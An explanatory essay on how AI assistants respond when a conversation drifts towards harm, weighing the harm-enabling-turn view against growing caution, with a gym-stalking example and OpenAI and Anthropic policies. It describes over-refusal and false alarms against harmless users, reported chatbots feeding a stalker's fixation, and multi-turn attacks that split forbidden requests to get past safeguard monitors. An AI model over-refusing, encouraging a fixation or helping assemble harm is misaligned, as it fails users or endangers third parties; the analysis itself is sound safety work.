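# How an AI assistant should respond when a conversation seems to be heading towards harm

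## What it means for a conversation to head somewhere harmful

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude answers people in ordinary language, one message at a time, taking the earlier conversation into account. Its developer trains it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with making a weapon or stalking somebody. But there is often reason to worry well before any such request. A user may grow angrier over an hour, or ask a series of ordinary questions that starts to look like a plan, without ever asking for anything that a rule forbids.

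People disagree about what the assistant should do in the meantime. Some think it should help as usual until a reply would itself do harm. Others think it should become more cautious as worrying signs add up, or ask questions, warn the user or redirect the conversation before it refuses anything.

The *trajectory* of a conversation is the direction it takes over several messages, as opposed to the content of any one message. A *warning sign* is something in the conversation that makes later harm more likely but is not itself a forbidden request. *Forecasted intent* is a guess, based on the conversation so far, at what a user will later ask for or do. *Early action* is any change the assistant makes to its behaviour because of warning signs, before a harmful request arrives. It can range from using a slightly more careful tone to closing the chat.

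### Why checks on single messages miss things

Developers first built safety checks to judge one message at a time. They trained the assistant to decline harmful requests, and many added a guardrail, a separate program that sorts messages or replies into safe and unsafe. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe that both methods mainly assess individual requests or replies. These checks suited the misuse researchers studied at the time, in which an attacker put the whole harmful aim into one prompt and kept rewording it until a version got past the checks.

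Meta's guardrail model Llama Guard 3 is typical. According to *TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks spread over several messages, the original release scores individual messages. To adapt it, the researchers gave it the whole conversation and instructions to consider what the user's requests were building towards. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that several moderation systems in use now consider the conversation around a message, and includes the Llama Guard family among them because it accepts a conversation as input.

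A series of acceptable messages can lead to harm in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the first, the answers become harmful when combined. Someone who wants to make something dangerous can ask for instructions in pieces, each of which a student might also ask for, and combine them afterwards. A *multi-turn attack* is an attempt to obtain forbidden help by spreading the request over several harmless-looking messages. Shen and colleagues cite evaluations in which even leading commercial models remained vulnerable to such attacks.

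At other times, evidence about the user accumulates. The latest question may have a trivial answer, such as a time on a public timetable, and only the assistant's knowledge of the person asking has changed. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a post about ChatGPT's newer safeguards, explains that a request that looks ordinary can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress or possible harmful intent. Those signs may come from a separate, earlier conversation.

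When answers add up, an assistant can in principle keep count of what it has given away. Shen and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let $g$ be the harmful aim, and let $x_t$ be everything on the table at turn $t$: the conversation so far, the user's newest message, and the reply that the assistant has drafted and the user has not yet seen. Write $\mathrm{Suff}(x_t,g)=1$ if all of that together would be enough for a capable person to carry out $g$, and $0$ if it would not. The *harm-enabling turn* is then

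$$t^*=\min\{t:\mathrm{Suff}(x_t,g)=1\},$$

or, in words, the first reply that would give the user enough, together with all that went before, to carry out the harm. If no reply ever does so, $t^*=\infty$. That covers every harmless conversation and also the harmful ones that never get far enough.

Under this definition, $t^*$ depends on the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages. If two people send identical messages, one conversation can become dangerous at turn six because the assistant went into detail, while the other never does because the assistant kept to generalities. Shen and colleagues therefore place their safeguard after the assistant drafts a reply and before the user receives it. The safeguard is a *monitor*, a separate model that reads the conversation and blocks or steers the assistant's replies.

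Evidence about a person is harder to count, and it can also suggest that they mean no harm. Asking when a class ends seems more innocent after ten messages about a surprise birthday party. *UniGuard* (2026), a paper on training guardrails, treats mistaking a risky request for a harmless one and mistaking a harmless request for a risky one as the same type of failure, caused by missing context from other turns. Considering more of the conversation should therefore clear some people as well as catch some. In its current guidance to its models, OpenAI seems to want both. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection of the Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave, on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer.

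An assistant may not use the whole conversation well even when it has access to it. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones. Long conversations also give a harmful trajectory more time to form.

### A conversation of five messages

Suppose a user tells a general-purpose assistant about a painful breakup. In his second message, he asks how to stop thinking about his former partner. In his third, he writes that she will regret leaving. In his fourth, he asks whether gyms tell callers who attends a class. In his fifth, he asks when the class ends and where people park.

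None of the five messages is a forbidden request. Messages one and two are very ordinary. Message three is a weak warning sign, because people say such things in the weeks after a breakup without meaning anything by them. Messages four and five would be routine questions on their own, but they are also warning signs when they follow message three.

In an innocent reading, he has a box of her belongings to return. She has stopped answering him, and he would rather not turn up at her door, so he thinks of the gym, where other people will be around. He wants to know whether the front desk would confirm that she still takes the class, when it ends, and where he can park, because the box is heavy.

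If the dangerous reading is right, he is angry that she is out of his reach, and he is working out where she will be and when, and where she will walk alone to her car.

Both readings fit all five messages. The man never mentions the box, which makes the innocent reading slightly less likely, but people leave out a lot when they type to a machine. Even if he has a box and means no harm, he may still frighten a woman who has stopped answering him, and she is not in the conversation to object.

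The reply to message five is the most likely harm-enabling turn, but whether it qualifies depends on what the assistant writes. Saying that classes usually last about an hour tells the user almost nothing, whereas searching the web and giving him that evening's timetable and a description of the car park provides a time and a place. The definition fits this case less well than the ones for which Shen and colleagues devised it. Their data come from chemistry and cybersecurity, where a lack of knowledge is often what prevents a person from causing harm. A man who already knows which gym she uses could wait outside without the assistant's help, so the evidence about the user matters more here than the information he requests.

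Real cases have come close to the example. In August 2026 a Florida court sentenced a 25-year-old former financial analyst to eight years' probation over threats against his former girlfriend. *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026) reports that he began writing to ChatGPT a few weeks after the relationship ended, and that the exchanges moved quickly from the breakup to explicit threats. He planned to wait for her with flowers in the car park of her gym and shoot her if she turned him down. According to an affidavit cited in CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026), he also told ChatGPT that he was tracking her schedule so he would know where to find her. OpenAI alerted the FBI. *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) describes a separate case in which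 a Pennsylvania man relied on a chatbot's advice while harassing 11 women, several of them employees of gyms and similar businesses.

These cases show that such trajectories exist, but they are much less help in recognising one by the fifth message. The Florida man wrote repeatedly that he was going to kill her, so nobody had to predict his intent, whereas the invented user has written nothing of the kind. The men who asked about a gym and then returned a box do not appear in court records, so we cannot tell from the news how many of them there are.

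### Three users who can look alike

At least three kinds of people could have sent those five messages.

A user with a hidden aim has already decided what to do, and talking is unlikely to change that. They will probably answer a question about their motives with a prepared story, and a warning may mainly teach them what to leave out next time. The assistant still controls what help it gives, so the most important thing is to withhold the part that would complete the harm.

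A user in growing distress or anger has no settled aim yet, and what they go on to do may depend partly on how the conversation goes. A bare refusal is a poor response because, besides withholding information, it may feed the grievance or end the only conversation the person is having about the matter. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company, advised by more than 170 mental health experts, trained ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm things down and guide people towards professional care.

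An assistant can also make this user worse. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers a California lawsuit that alleges OpenAI did this. OpenAI has replied that it keeps improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* reports that the outlet identified at least ten cases in which a chatbot fed a user's fixation on another person. Carrying on agreeably with someone in this state therefore carries risks, even if the assistant never gives them anything useful.

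The harmless user raises alarming subjects without meaning any harm. This might be a novelist, a nurse, a worried parent, or the man with the box. This person mostly just needs the answer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, lists ways an assistant can fail such a person, including assuming bad intent unnecessarily, piling on warnings, moralising, and misjudging a request as harmful because of superficial features. It also says that Claude should not assist someone who has clearly displayed an intention to harm others. The five messages are difficult almost entirely because it is hard to tell whether they display such an intention clearly.

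Choosing a response is hard mainly because the assistant usually doesn't know which kind of user it is talking to. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of dialogues in which an ordinary user and an attacker ask the same harmless-looking questions. A user's intentions can also change during a conversation. Someone who begins in distress can end with a settled plan, as seems to have happened in Florida. When the assistant decides how to respond to a message partway through a conversation, it is therefore deciding for everyone who might have sent that message.

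### What the assistant can do

The possible responses run roughly from mild to severe. The examples show what each might look like as a reply to message five.

| Response | What it means | As a reply to message five |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Answer as for anyone else | Looks up the class and the parking, and gives both |
| Ask | Put a question before answering | Asks what he is hoping to do at the gym |
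| Warn | Point out a danger or a limit, with or without an answer | Tells him that turning up unannounced could frighten her and get him into trouble |
| Slow down | Put off the answer and attend to something else first | Goes back to message three and asks how he is coping |
| Answer in part | Give the harmless part and leave out the rest | Explains that a gym should keep members' attendance private, and gives no time or place |
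| Refuse | Decline the request, but stay in the conversation | Tells him that it won't help to work out where she will be |
| End the chat | Decline and accept no further messages | Closes the conversation |

The second row is a *clarifying question*, which the assistant asks before answering to find out what the user wants, or why. Answering it takes an honest user a few seconds. Asking too often annoys users, and Anthropic's list of faults includes checking in more than necessary on simple tasks.

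A *safe completion* is a reply that gives the harmless part of what the user asked for and leaves out the dangerous part. In its post on context, OpenAI describes its recent work as building on this approach. But a partial answer can mislead a user who takes it for a full one. Anthropic's rule is that Claude must tell the user when it isn't fully helping, but doesn't have to say why.

The rows are ordered roughly by how much help the assistant withdraws, which is different from how much the response hurts. The man with the box might barely notice a partial answer but be hurt by a warning that treats him as a stalker. An assistant can also combine responses, for example by refusing the timetable and asking how he is coping in the same reply. Ending the chat is the bluntest response because it rules out all the others, along with any chance to correct a mistake. In the set-up that Shen and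 colleagues tested, the monitor could only pass or block a reply, and a block ended the dialogue. They chose this for simplicity and note that a system could let the conversation continue after a block. A report to the police, such as the one OpenAI made in the Florida case, happens outside the conversation and can accompany any of the seven responses.

A *false alarm* is early action taken against a user who meant no harm. It doesn't have to be a refusal; even asking the man with the box a suspicious question counts. *Over-refusal* means declining a request that the assistant should have answered. The two overlap, but an assistant can also over-refuse a single clumsily worded request without predicting where the conversation is heading.

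How often false alarms happen depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of all conversations that are heading towards harm. Nobody has published a good figure for conversations like the one about the gym, but OpenAI contrasts hundreds of millions of safe interactions a day with "much rarer" cases that call for added caution. When the base rate is that low, most of the people who show a genuine warning sign can still be harmless.

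Researchers use *matched benign conversations*, harmless conversations built to resemble harmful ones, to test whether an assistant or a monitor is reacting to real danger or only to alarming words. Shen and colleagues made theirs from innocent questions that share technical vocabulary with dangerous ones. A matched conversation for the five messages would keep the breakup, the gym and the car park, but the man's only concern would be the box.

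## The case for waiting until an answer would do harm

On this view, an assistant should judge each reply by how much it would add to the user's ability to do harm, not by what the user may be thinking. It should help as usual until the harm-enabling turn, when its answer would make the harm possible, and withhold that answer. Shen and colleagues define this idea most precisely in their work on TurnGate, a monitor they built to detect that turn. They designed it for technical attacks, so applying it to every troubling conversation goes further than they do.

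### The argument step by step

1. An assistant that only talks can contribute to a harm only through its replies.
2. Until the harm-enabling turn, those replies do not add up to enough for anyone to carry out the harm.
3. A refusal at that turn therefore prevents whatever an earlier refusal would have prevented.
4. An earlier refusal also falls on people who mean no harm, and they lose the rest of the conversation.
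5. So the assistant should wait.

Suppose an attacker needs six pieces of technical information and asks for one in each message. Refusing either the third request or the sixth would stop him from doing what he planned. Now suppose a chemistry student asks the same first five questions while revising for an exam, and then stops. If the assistant starts refusing at the third message, she loses three answers she would have received had it waited until the sixth. The assistant can't tell the two people apart at message three, so it has to treat them alike. Shen and colleagues conclude that blocking exactly at the turn that would enable harm is the only way to stop the harm while keeping all the usefulness of the earlier answers.

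Waiting also lets the assistant base its decision on its own draft, which helps because it usually can't check what users tell it about themselves. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, what the user will do with the answer, or what safeguards exist outside the model. OpenAI gives this as a reason for writing detailed policies, not for waiting, but it also supports waiting, because a rule about replies requires less of this missing information than a rule about people.

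The weakest claim in the argument is that a refusal at the last moment prevents as much harm as an early one, which is true only if the assistant recognises the moment when it comes. An assistant that stops at message three can misjudge by a message or two and still be in time, but one that aims for message six and misses has handed over everything, and nobody can take it back. Supporters of waiting can answer that assistants should get better at recognising that moment, because any safety margin means refusing some honest users. But having no margin is risky too, and how wide it should be depends on how bad the harm is.

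### Good faith in the companies' written rules

Both OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to start from good faith. Neither tells them to ignore what a conversation reveals about the user.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) told models to obey users and developers except where an instruction fell into specific categories that called for refusal or a safe completion. This is close to the waiting view, because the exception depends on the instruction and not on the person giving it. The spec also had a section called "Assume best intentions", which OpenAI illustrated in March 2026 with a request for a business plan for a tobacco company. A good reply gives the plan without first making the user deal with ethical questions. The example shows that the model shouldn't moralise about a lawful business, but it gives little guidance on a user whose earlier messages are the source of the worry.

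OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 and arranged it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America, minimising harm in the revised Spec means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. A model can apply a list of forbidden categories without considering who is asking, but it is harder to judge foreseeable consequences that way, since the same timetable has different consequences depending on who uses it.

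The new subsection, "consider context carefully", only partly supports waiting. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarised its several pages as saying that the model should adjust to the conversation and the user's history, but shouldn't overgeneralise from them, let them override the details of a request, or give away private information. The warning against overgeneralising supports waiting, since one bitter sentence about a former partner shouldn't change how the model reads every later question. But a model that adjusts to a user's history is no longer judging the reply by its content alone.

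Mowshowitz also quotes a passage in which OpenAI says it wants the model to help users reflect, for instance before they send an angry email, but not to treat its own prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The passage is about users' own good. Someone who favours waiting could ask for the same restraint over predicted wrongdoing, since a man who might decide to hurt somebody has not yet decided to. OpenAI doesn't make that argument, and if the model wrongly holds back, the email embarrasses the user, whereas a planned attack hurts a third person.

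It is difficult to tell how the guidance applies in a hard case. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that every consideration supports the same response, so neither a model nor a reader can learn which should take priority when they conflict. Suppose an example showed a user announcing a murder and then asking for the victim's address. Everybody would refuse, but the example wouldn't show how to respond to a man who writes that his former partner will regret leaving and then asks about parking. This is a fault by OpenAI's own account, since in March it described the Spec's examples as usually built on a hard prompt near an important boundary. Mowshowitz otherwise finds the revised Spec much like the previous version in philosophy and in practice, and calls that version a solid document.

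Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on judgement than on categories. Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is never "trivially safe", since it can keep people from getting information or finishing legitimate work. When a request is borderline, Claude should consider what would happen if it acted on the charitable reading. If a user lies to get help, part of the responsibility for any harm shifts to the user, and Claude has behaved reasonably if it made sensible use of the information it had.

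Anthropic also says that a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a student who then breaks into one. This fits the waiting view, in which the assistant is responsible for what it provides and the user for what they do with it. But Anthropic allows that both locksmiths may have done wrong. Whether the teacher did wrong presumably depends on what he had noticed about the student, and the waiting view would have him pay little attention to that.

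These documents describe what the companies want. Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the text.

### Imagining everyone who might send the message

In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, and to choose the best reply for all of them together. Because so many people write to Claude, each decision about how to reply is more like a policy than an individual choice. This thought experiment has become a common way of reasoning about good faith.

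Anthropic's example is a question about which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. If a thousand people sent it, a few might want to hurt somebody, but most would be curious or want to avoid an accident. The information is easy to find, so explaining what not to mix gives little help to anyone planning harm, while assuming malice would insult everyone else. Claude should hesitate more if the message asks for detailed step-by-step instructions for making such gases at home.

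The right response depends on how much harm or good an answer could do, as well as on the share of senders who mean harm. Anthropic writes that Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use them to harm others, and should carry out other tasks even if most of the people asking mean harm, because they could do little damage with the answer or because it would greatly benefit the rest.

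A simple inequality shows how these judgements fit together. It is a simplification, since Anthropic gives no formula and also tells Claude to weigh such things as whether the harm is reversible, how many people it reaches and how vulnerable they are. Let $p$ be the share of senders who would use the reply to do harm, $h$ the extra harm each of them could do because of the reply, and $b$ the benefit to each of the others. Answering does more good than harm when

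$$(1-p)\,b > p\,h.$$

If one sender in a thousand is dangerous, refusing is better only when the extra harm is more than 999 times the benefit. If one in a million is dangerous, the extra harm has to be nearly a million times the benefit. The harm from a recipe for a weapon that could kill thousands easily exceeds that threshold.

The inequality gives the waiting view its strongest support. Supporters argue that $h$ is close to zero before the harm-enabling turn, so the assistant should answer whatever $p$ is. At that turn, $h$ can be so large that the assistant should refuse even if $p$ is tiny. The assistant doesn't need a good estimate of how many senders are dangerous in either case, which matters because that is the information it is least likely to have.

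The difficult cases are those where $h$ is moderate. Knowing when a gym class ends won't help anyone kill thousands of people, but it might help a man find a woman he wants to harm. An honest user also gains little from being told, since he could look it up in a minute. Because neither the harm nor the benefit is large enough to settle the matter, the decision depends on $p$, and the assistant again has to guess whether the user means harm.

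It also matters which thousand people the assistant imagines. Among a thousand people who only ask what time a gym class ends, nearly all just want to go to the class. If they had first written about a breakup, then that their ex would regret leaving, and then asked whether gyms reveal who attends, most may still be harmless, but a larger share probably isn't. Anthropic frames the exercise around everyone who might plausibly send a given context, and suggests that thinking in policies can help when users split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. So the exercise supports good faith, but it still takes account of warning signs through their effect on $p$.

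### Harmless facts and stated aims

Anthropic gives the standard objection to judging a request by its content alone. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife if a user simply asks, but should refuse if he says he wants to use the knife to kill his sister, even though both requests call for the same woodworking advice. Claude may also address his stated intent to kill her. Anthropic thinks it fine for Claude to stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user claims he was joking or changes the subject.

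A careful supporter of waiting can accept the knife example, since which turn enables harm depends on the user's messages as well as the assistant's replies. Once the man has stated his aim, the assistant can judge whether its reply would help him achieve it. Under this version of the view, the assistant may use anything the user has stated but may not act on suspicion alone.

The version is reasonable, but it exposes a gap in the definition. Deciding whether a conversation contains enough to carry out a harmful aim requires knowing the aim. Shen and colleagues knew it because they gave each simulated attacker an aim before the conversation began, but an assistant talking to a stranger doesn't have that information. It can get round the problem where the list of serious aims is short. Before it sends a reply about chemistry, for example, it can check whether the conversation, with that reply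 included, would let anyone make a known weapon. It can't do the same for timetables, because almost any fact about where people go and when could serve some harmful aim. In such cases the assistant must either wait for the user to announce a plan, which a careful stalker will never do, or guess at the aim, which amounts to forecasting intent.

A remark like "she will regret leaving" gives the assistant more than a suspicion but doesn't state an aim. Supporters of waiting have to decide whether to count such remarks as statements of intent. If they do, they will treat many heartbroken people as threats, but if they don't, a user can reveal a good deal about his state of mind without the assistant ever acting on it.

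### Conversations that never reach a harmful request

A person in crisis may write for three hours about how worthless he feels without asking for any information, so his conversation has no harm-enabling turn. A monitor built to stop information reaching attackers can reasonably ignore that conversation. But waiting for a harm-enabling turn would be a very bad rule for an assistant, because it would not distinguish a man talking himself towards suicide from a man planning a holiday.

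The best reply is that the waiting view is about when to withhold help, and a person in crisis needs more of it. An assistant that follows this view can still ask how the person is, keep talking about the subject, or tell them where to find support. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as part of being helpful. By default, Claude suggests professional help when people discuss personal struggles. Users who only want to vent can turn this off, provided there are no signs of risk. In this case, Anthropic lets warning signs change what Claude does even though nobody has made a forbidden request.

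That reply deals with silence but not with encouragement. If a user insists that a stranger secretly loves him, and the assistant keeps agreeing, its replies do harm even though they contain no useful facts. I think supporters have to widen the test to ask what a reply adds to the user's resolve as well as to his knowledge. But while a user can reach a point where he knows enough to carry out a task, resolve grows gradually, and no single agreeable sentence makes him act. The wider test might well lead the assistant to start disagreeing early, which would mean mostly giving up on waiting.

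### Refusing after giving most of the answer

Five pieces out of six are often very useful, although the chemistry example relied on the assumption that they are useless. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) uses the term "support turns" for earlier exchanges whose information the user reuses, combines or puts into practice at the end. To label them, the researchers have a model read a whole harmful conversation and pick out the exchanges that materially helped. They tell it to prefer those whose concrete details would still be dangerous if the conversation claimed to be about prevention. The researchers therefore assume that some replies before the last one are dangerous in their own right, but their instruction isn't evidence of how often that happens or how much of the final harm depends on those replies.

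If an earlier reply was dangerous by itself, the assistant should have withheld it, and waiting never required the assistant to give it. The case is harder when the first five pieces are difficult to get and the sixth is in standard textbooks. Read literally, the definition has the assistant give the five difficult pieces and refuse the easy one. The sensible fix is to treat anything a capable person could readily find elsewhere as something the user already has. The harm-enabling turn then moves back to the fifth message. This keeps the principle, but the assistant has to estimate what is easy to find, and the honest student loses one more answer.

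Supporters can also point out that the reply isn't the only safeguard. Anthropic tells Claude that it needn't act as if it were the last line of defence, since the company and the businesses that deploy Claude can have their own safeguards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic uses. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to record whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should look at it. With Claude Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because these figures measure agreement with that classifier, they don't establish how often the method was right about users.

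Having someone else review a conversation lets the assistant keep helping in the meantime. This burdens an honest user less than a refusal would, though some would object to a stranger reading their chat. Review can't take back a reply that the assistant has already sent. It is most useful against people who come back repeatedly or need time to act, and least useful against someone who is already on his way to do harm.

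### What waiting would mean for the man asking about the gym

An assistant that waits would answer the first four messages as any other helpful assistant would. It would suggest ways to stop dwelling on the relationship, respond to the hurt in the third message without treating it as a threat, and explain that a gym shouldn't tell callers who attends its classes.

At the fifth message, a strict supporter would have the assistant look up the class and the parking and give him both, because he has stated no plan to hurt anyone and could wait outside all evening without help. The reply would save him the wait, but a strict supporter has to regard that as a small addition to what he could already do. A less strict supporter might treat the third message as part of what he has told the assistant, and have it say only that classes usually last about an hour.

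Either of them would stop at a request for information about *her*. If he asked the assistant to find out whether she had booked for that evening, or which car was hers, the reply would give him information that is not in any public timetable. OpenAI's revised rules may point the same way. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's explanation of its highest-level rules now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private information and less on preventing physical harm, a change he dislikes. A threat in the third message would also change the answer, because the man would then have stated his aim.

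If the man is harmless and just has a box in the boot of his car, he gets his answer and never learns that the assistant had doubts about him. But if he is dangerous, the assistant has told him when to be at the gym. Supporters of waiting accept that risk because he could have read the same times on the gym's website.

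## The case for growing more cautious as warning signs add up

If a gym receptionist heard a man say that his former partner would regret leaving him, and he then asked when her class ended, the receptionist would probably not tell him, even if the timetable was pinned to the wall. People who favour growing caution want an assistant to act similarly. Earlier messages change what a later request means, so they think the assistant should become more careful as warning signs add up and stay careful until it has a good reason to relax.

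The assistant might change its tone after one worrying remark, leave out a detail after three, and refuse only when the whole conversation points towards harm. OpenAI has largely put this idea into practice and published some figures on how well it works.

### How the evidence adds up

When an answer could do moderate harm, even supporters of the waiting view have to rely on $p$, the share of senders who would use the reply to do harm. Warning signs are usually the only information the assistant has about $p$, so supporters of growing caution think ignoring them would be unreasonable.

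Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, describes how each message should change the estimate. It is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{message}\mid\text{user means harm})}{P(\text{message}\mid\text{user means no harm})}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that for every person who writes about a breakup while planning to hurt a former partner, 10,000 others write about one with no such plan. If people planning harm are ten times as likely to add that their ex will regret leaving, the odds that someone who says this is planning harm are 1 to 1,000. If they are also ten times as likely to ask whether gyms reveal who attends, the odds become 1 to 100. About 99% of people who send both messages are still harmless, but the risk is about a hundred times what it was at the start.

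How the assistant should respond to those odds depends on what the response costs. Let $c$ be the cost of a cautious response to an honest user, and $r$ the harm it prevents when the user is dangerous. Caution is worthwhile when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{c}{r}.$$

At odds of 1 to 100 that a user means harm, a response has to prevent more than a hundred times the harm it would do to an honest user. A vaguer answer about class times may meet that test, since an honest user would only have to spend a minute on the gym's website. A visit from the police would harm him far more, so it needs much stronger evidence. Supporters therefore want a range of responses, not just a choice between helping and refusing.

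A defender of waiting can point out that $r$ is small as well, because a dangerous man can also look up the class. This is a fair objection to withholding public facts, but a weaker one to the other things a cautious assistant would do, such as declining to help him plan his evening around her or returning to the remark that caused the worry.

The multiplication also goes wrong if the assistant counts the same evidence twice. Ten bitter messages in one evening are mostly one sign repeated, and an assistant that counted them as ten separate signs would soon see anyone who vents at length as a threat. It would make the same mistake with a novelist who spends months on a murder story. The assistant should also lower its estimate when it sees reassuring signs. If a user mentions that he and his former partner have agreed a time for him to return her things, the assistant should become somewhat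 less cautious, even though it can't check whether he is telling the truth.

Supporters also want caution to persist, as Anthropic already allows within a single conversation once a user has said he wants to kill someone. If caution didn't persist, a user who was refused could reword the request and be treated as if he had never made the first one. The same reasoning applies across separate chats, since a user can open a new one in a second. But a man who was furious in March may have calmed down by June, and an assistant that never forgot would keep treating him as if he were still furious. So persistent caution also needs to lapse eventually.

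### How ChatGPT carries caution into later chats

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI described two changes to ChatGPT that follow this reasoning. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to other people. The company may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

In the first change, made with advice from mental health experts, OpenAI revised its model policies and trained ChatGPT to notice signs that emerge gradually and consider them when interpreting later requests. If the signs are serious, ChatGPT should try to calm the situation, withhold harmful details or steer the user towards something safer. If they aren't, it should help as usual. The announcement doesn't describe the training examples.

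The second change lets ChatGPT use what it learned in one conversation during another. It relies on what OpenAI calls *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier events that may matter in rare, high-risk situations.

1. A conversation contains signs of a serious risk.
2. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes a brief factual note about them.
3. The system keeps the note for a limited time. OpenAI doesn't give the length.
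4. If the user starts another conversation in which the note bears on a serious safety concern, ChatGPT takes the note into account.
5. ChatGPT then answers with more care than the new conversation alone would call for.

Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should write a note, how much of the earlier conversation it should consider, and for how long. OpenAI distinguishes the notes from ChatGPT's general memory, which exists to personalise its answers. There is a separate dispute about whether it is acceptable to hide such notes from users.

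The fourth step is the hardest to understand from the outside, because OpenAI doesn't explain how stored notes are matched to new requests. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to use a note only when it is relevant to a serious concern, but it keeps notes because a later conversation can look harmless without them. Some system therefore has to check even ordinary-looking requests against the notes to find out whether any are relevant. If that check is too loose, one bad evening will affect the answers to a user's unrelated questions for weeks, and if it is too strict, it will miss the cases the notes were introduced to catch.

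OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations that it had designed to resemble high-risk situations, and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. It reported these improvements:

| Where the risk emerged | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

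GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The gains look large, but OpenAI did not publish the rates of safe responses before the changes. If "50%" is a relative increase, the rate might have risen from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%. ChatGPT would still fail in 10% of difficult conversations in the first case and 70% in the second.

For the same reason, the figures don't show which kind of case ChatGPT now handles best. A 16% increase would raise a rate of 80% to about 93%, while a 52% increase would raise a rate of 40% to only about 61%. The 16% increase could therefore mean that ChatGPT already handled harm to others well, or that it handled it badly and barely improved.

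OpenAI also had the summaries scored in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more to a user who has done nothing wrong, because a false summary can affect how ChatGPT treats him in a conversation where he has no reason to correct it. An average of 4.34 could come from many summaries with trivial errors or from fewer with serious ones.

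OpenAI found that adding the summaries to ordinary conversations left the quality of replies broadly the same, and that users had no meaningful preference either way. This is some evidence that a note about an earlier crisis won't worsen replies to unrelated requests. It is much weaker evidence about false alarms, because the people most at risk of one are harmless users who say alarming things, and a test of everyday chats will include few of them. OpenAI gave no false alarm rate for these users. Measuring how the assistant treats them would require benign conversations matched to the harmful ones.

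### The limits OpenAI announced in October 2026

OpenAI announced further restrictions on 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will give more conservative answers to questions with answers that could be misused when recent chats show warning signs of possible violence. OpenAI didn't define these warning signs and acknowledged that it was still working out how to recognise them reliably.

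ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems to be fixating on violence or seriously harming another person. If it ends several chats for this reason, OpenAI may pause the account. This is much harsher than the approach in May, which aimed to calm people down and guide them to help. Ending a chat may interrupt an obsession that hours of conversation would feed, and the pause stops the user from opening another chat. But ending the chat also removes any chance to talk an angry person out of violence, and someone can think caution should grow without thinking it should grow this far.

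Several of the other limits don't depend on warning signs. ChatGPT will give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing suggests that they intend violence. It will give users of every age less detail about past mass attacks and the attackers, whatever their reason for asking and even if other websites have the information. People will still be able to ask how attacks affected victims and communities and how to spot warning signs, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026).

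A rule that applies to everybody means OpenAI doesn't have to guess who is dangerous, but it also gives a historian the same shortened answer as a would-be attacker. The company may have judged that a detailed reconstruction of a massacre has little value to most people, or it may not trust its reading of warning signs enough to rely on it here. These limits also restrict people who have shown no signs of danger, so the argument for growing more cautious as warning signs add up can't justify them.

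The limits for teenagers also depend on OpenAI's system for estimating whether a user is under 18. Adults it misjudges can prove their age through an outside company, Persona. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gave no figures on how often the system misjudges adults.

OpenAI planned to begin introducing the new safeguards within weeks, but gave no date for any of them. Age prediction was already running, as were alerts, expanded in July, that tell parents when OpenAI has deactivated a teenager's linked account over violence. Alerts for temporary pauses were still in development. By early December, public reports did not make clear how much of the rest had reached users. On 16 November OpenAI released tools that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help, but its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents them as measures against that abuse, not violence.

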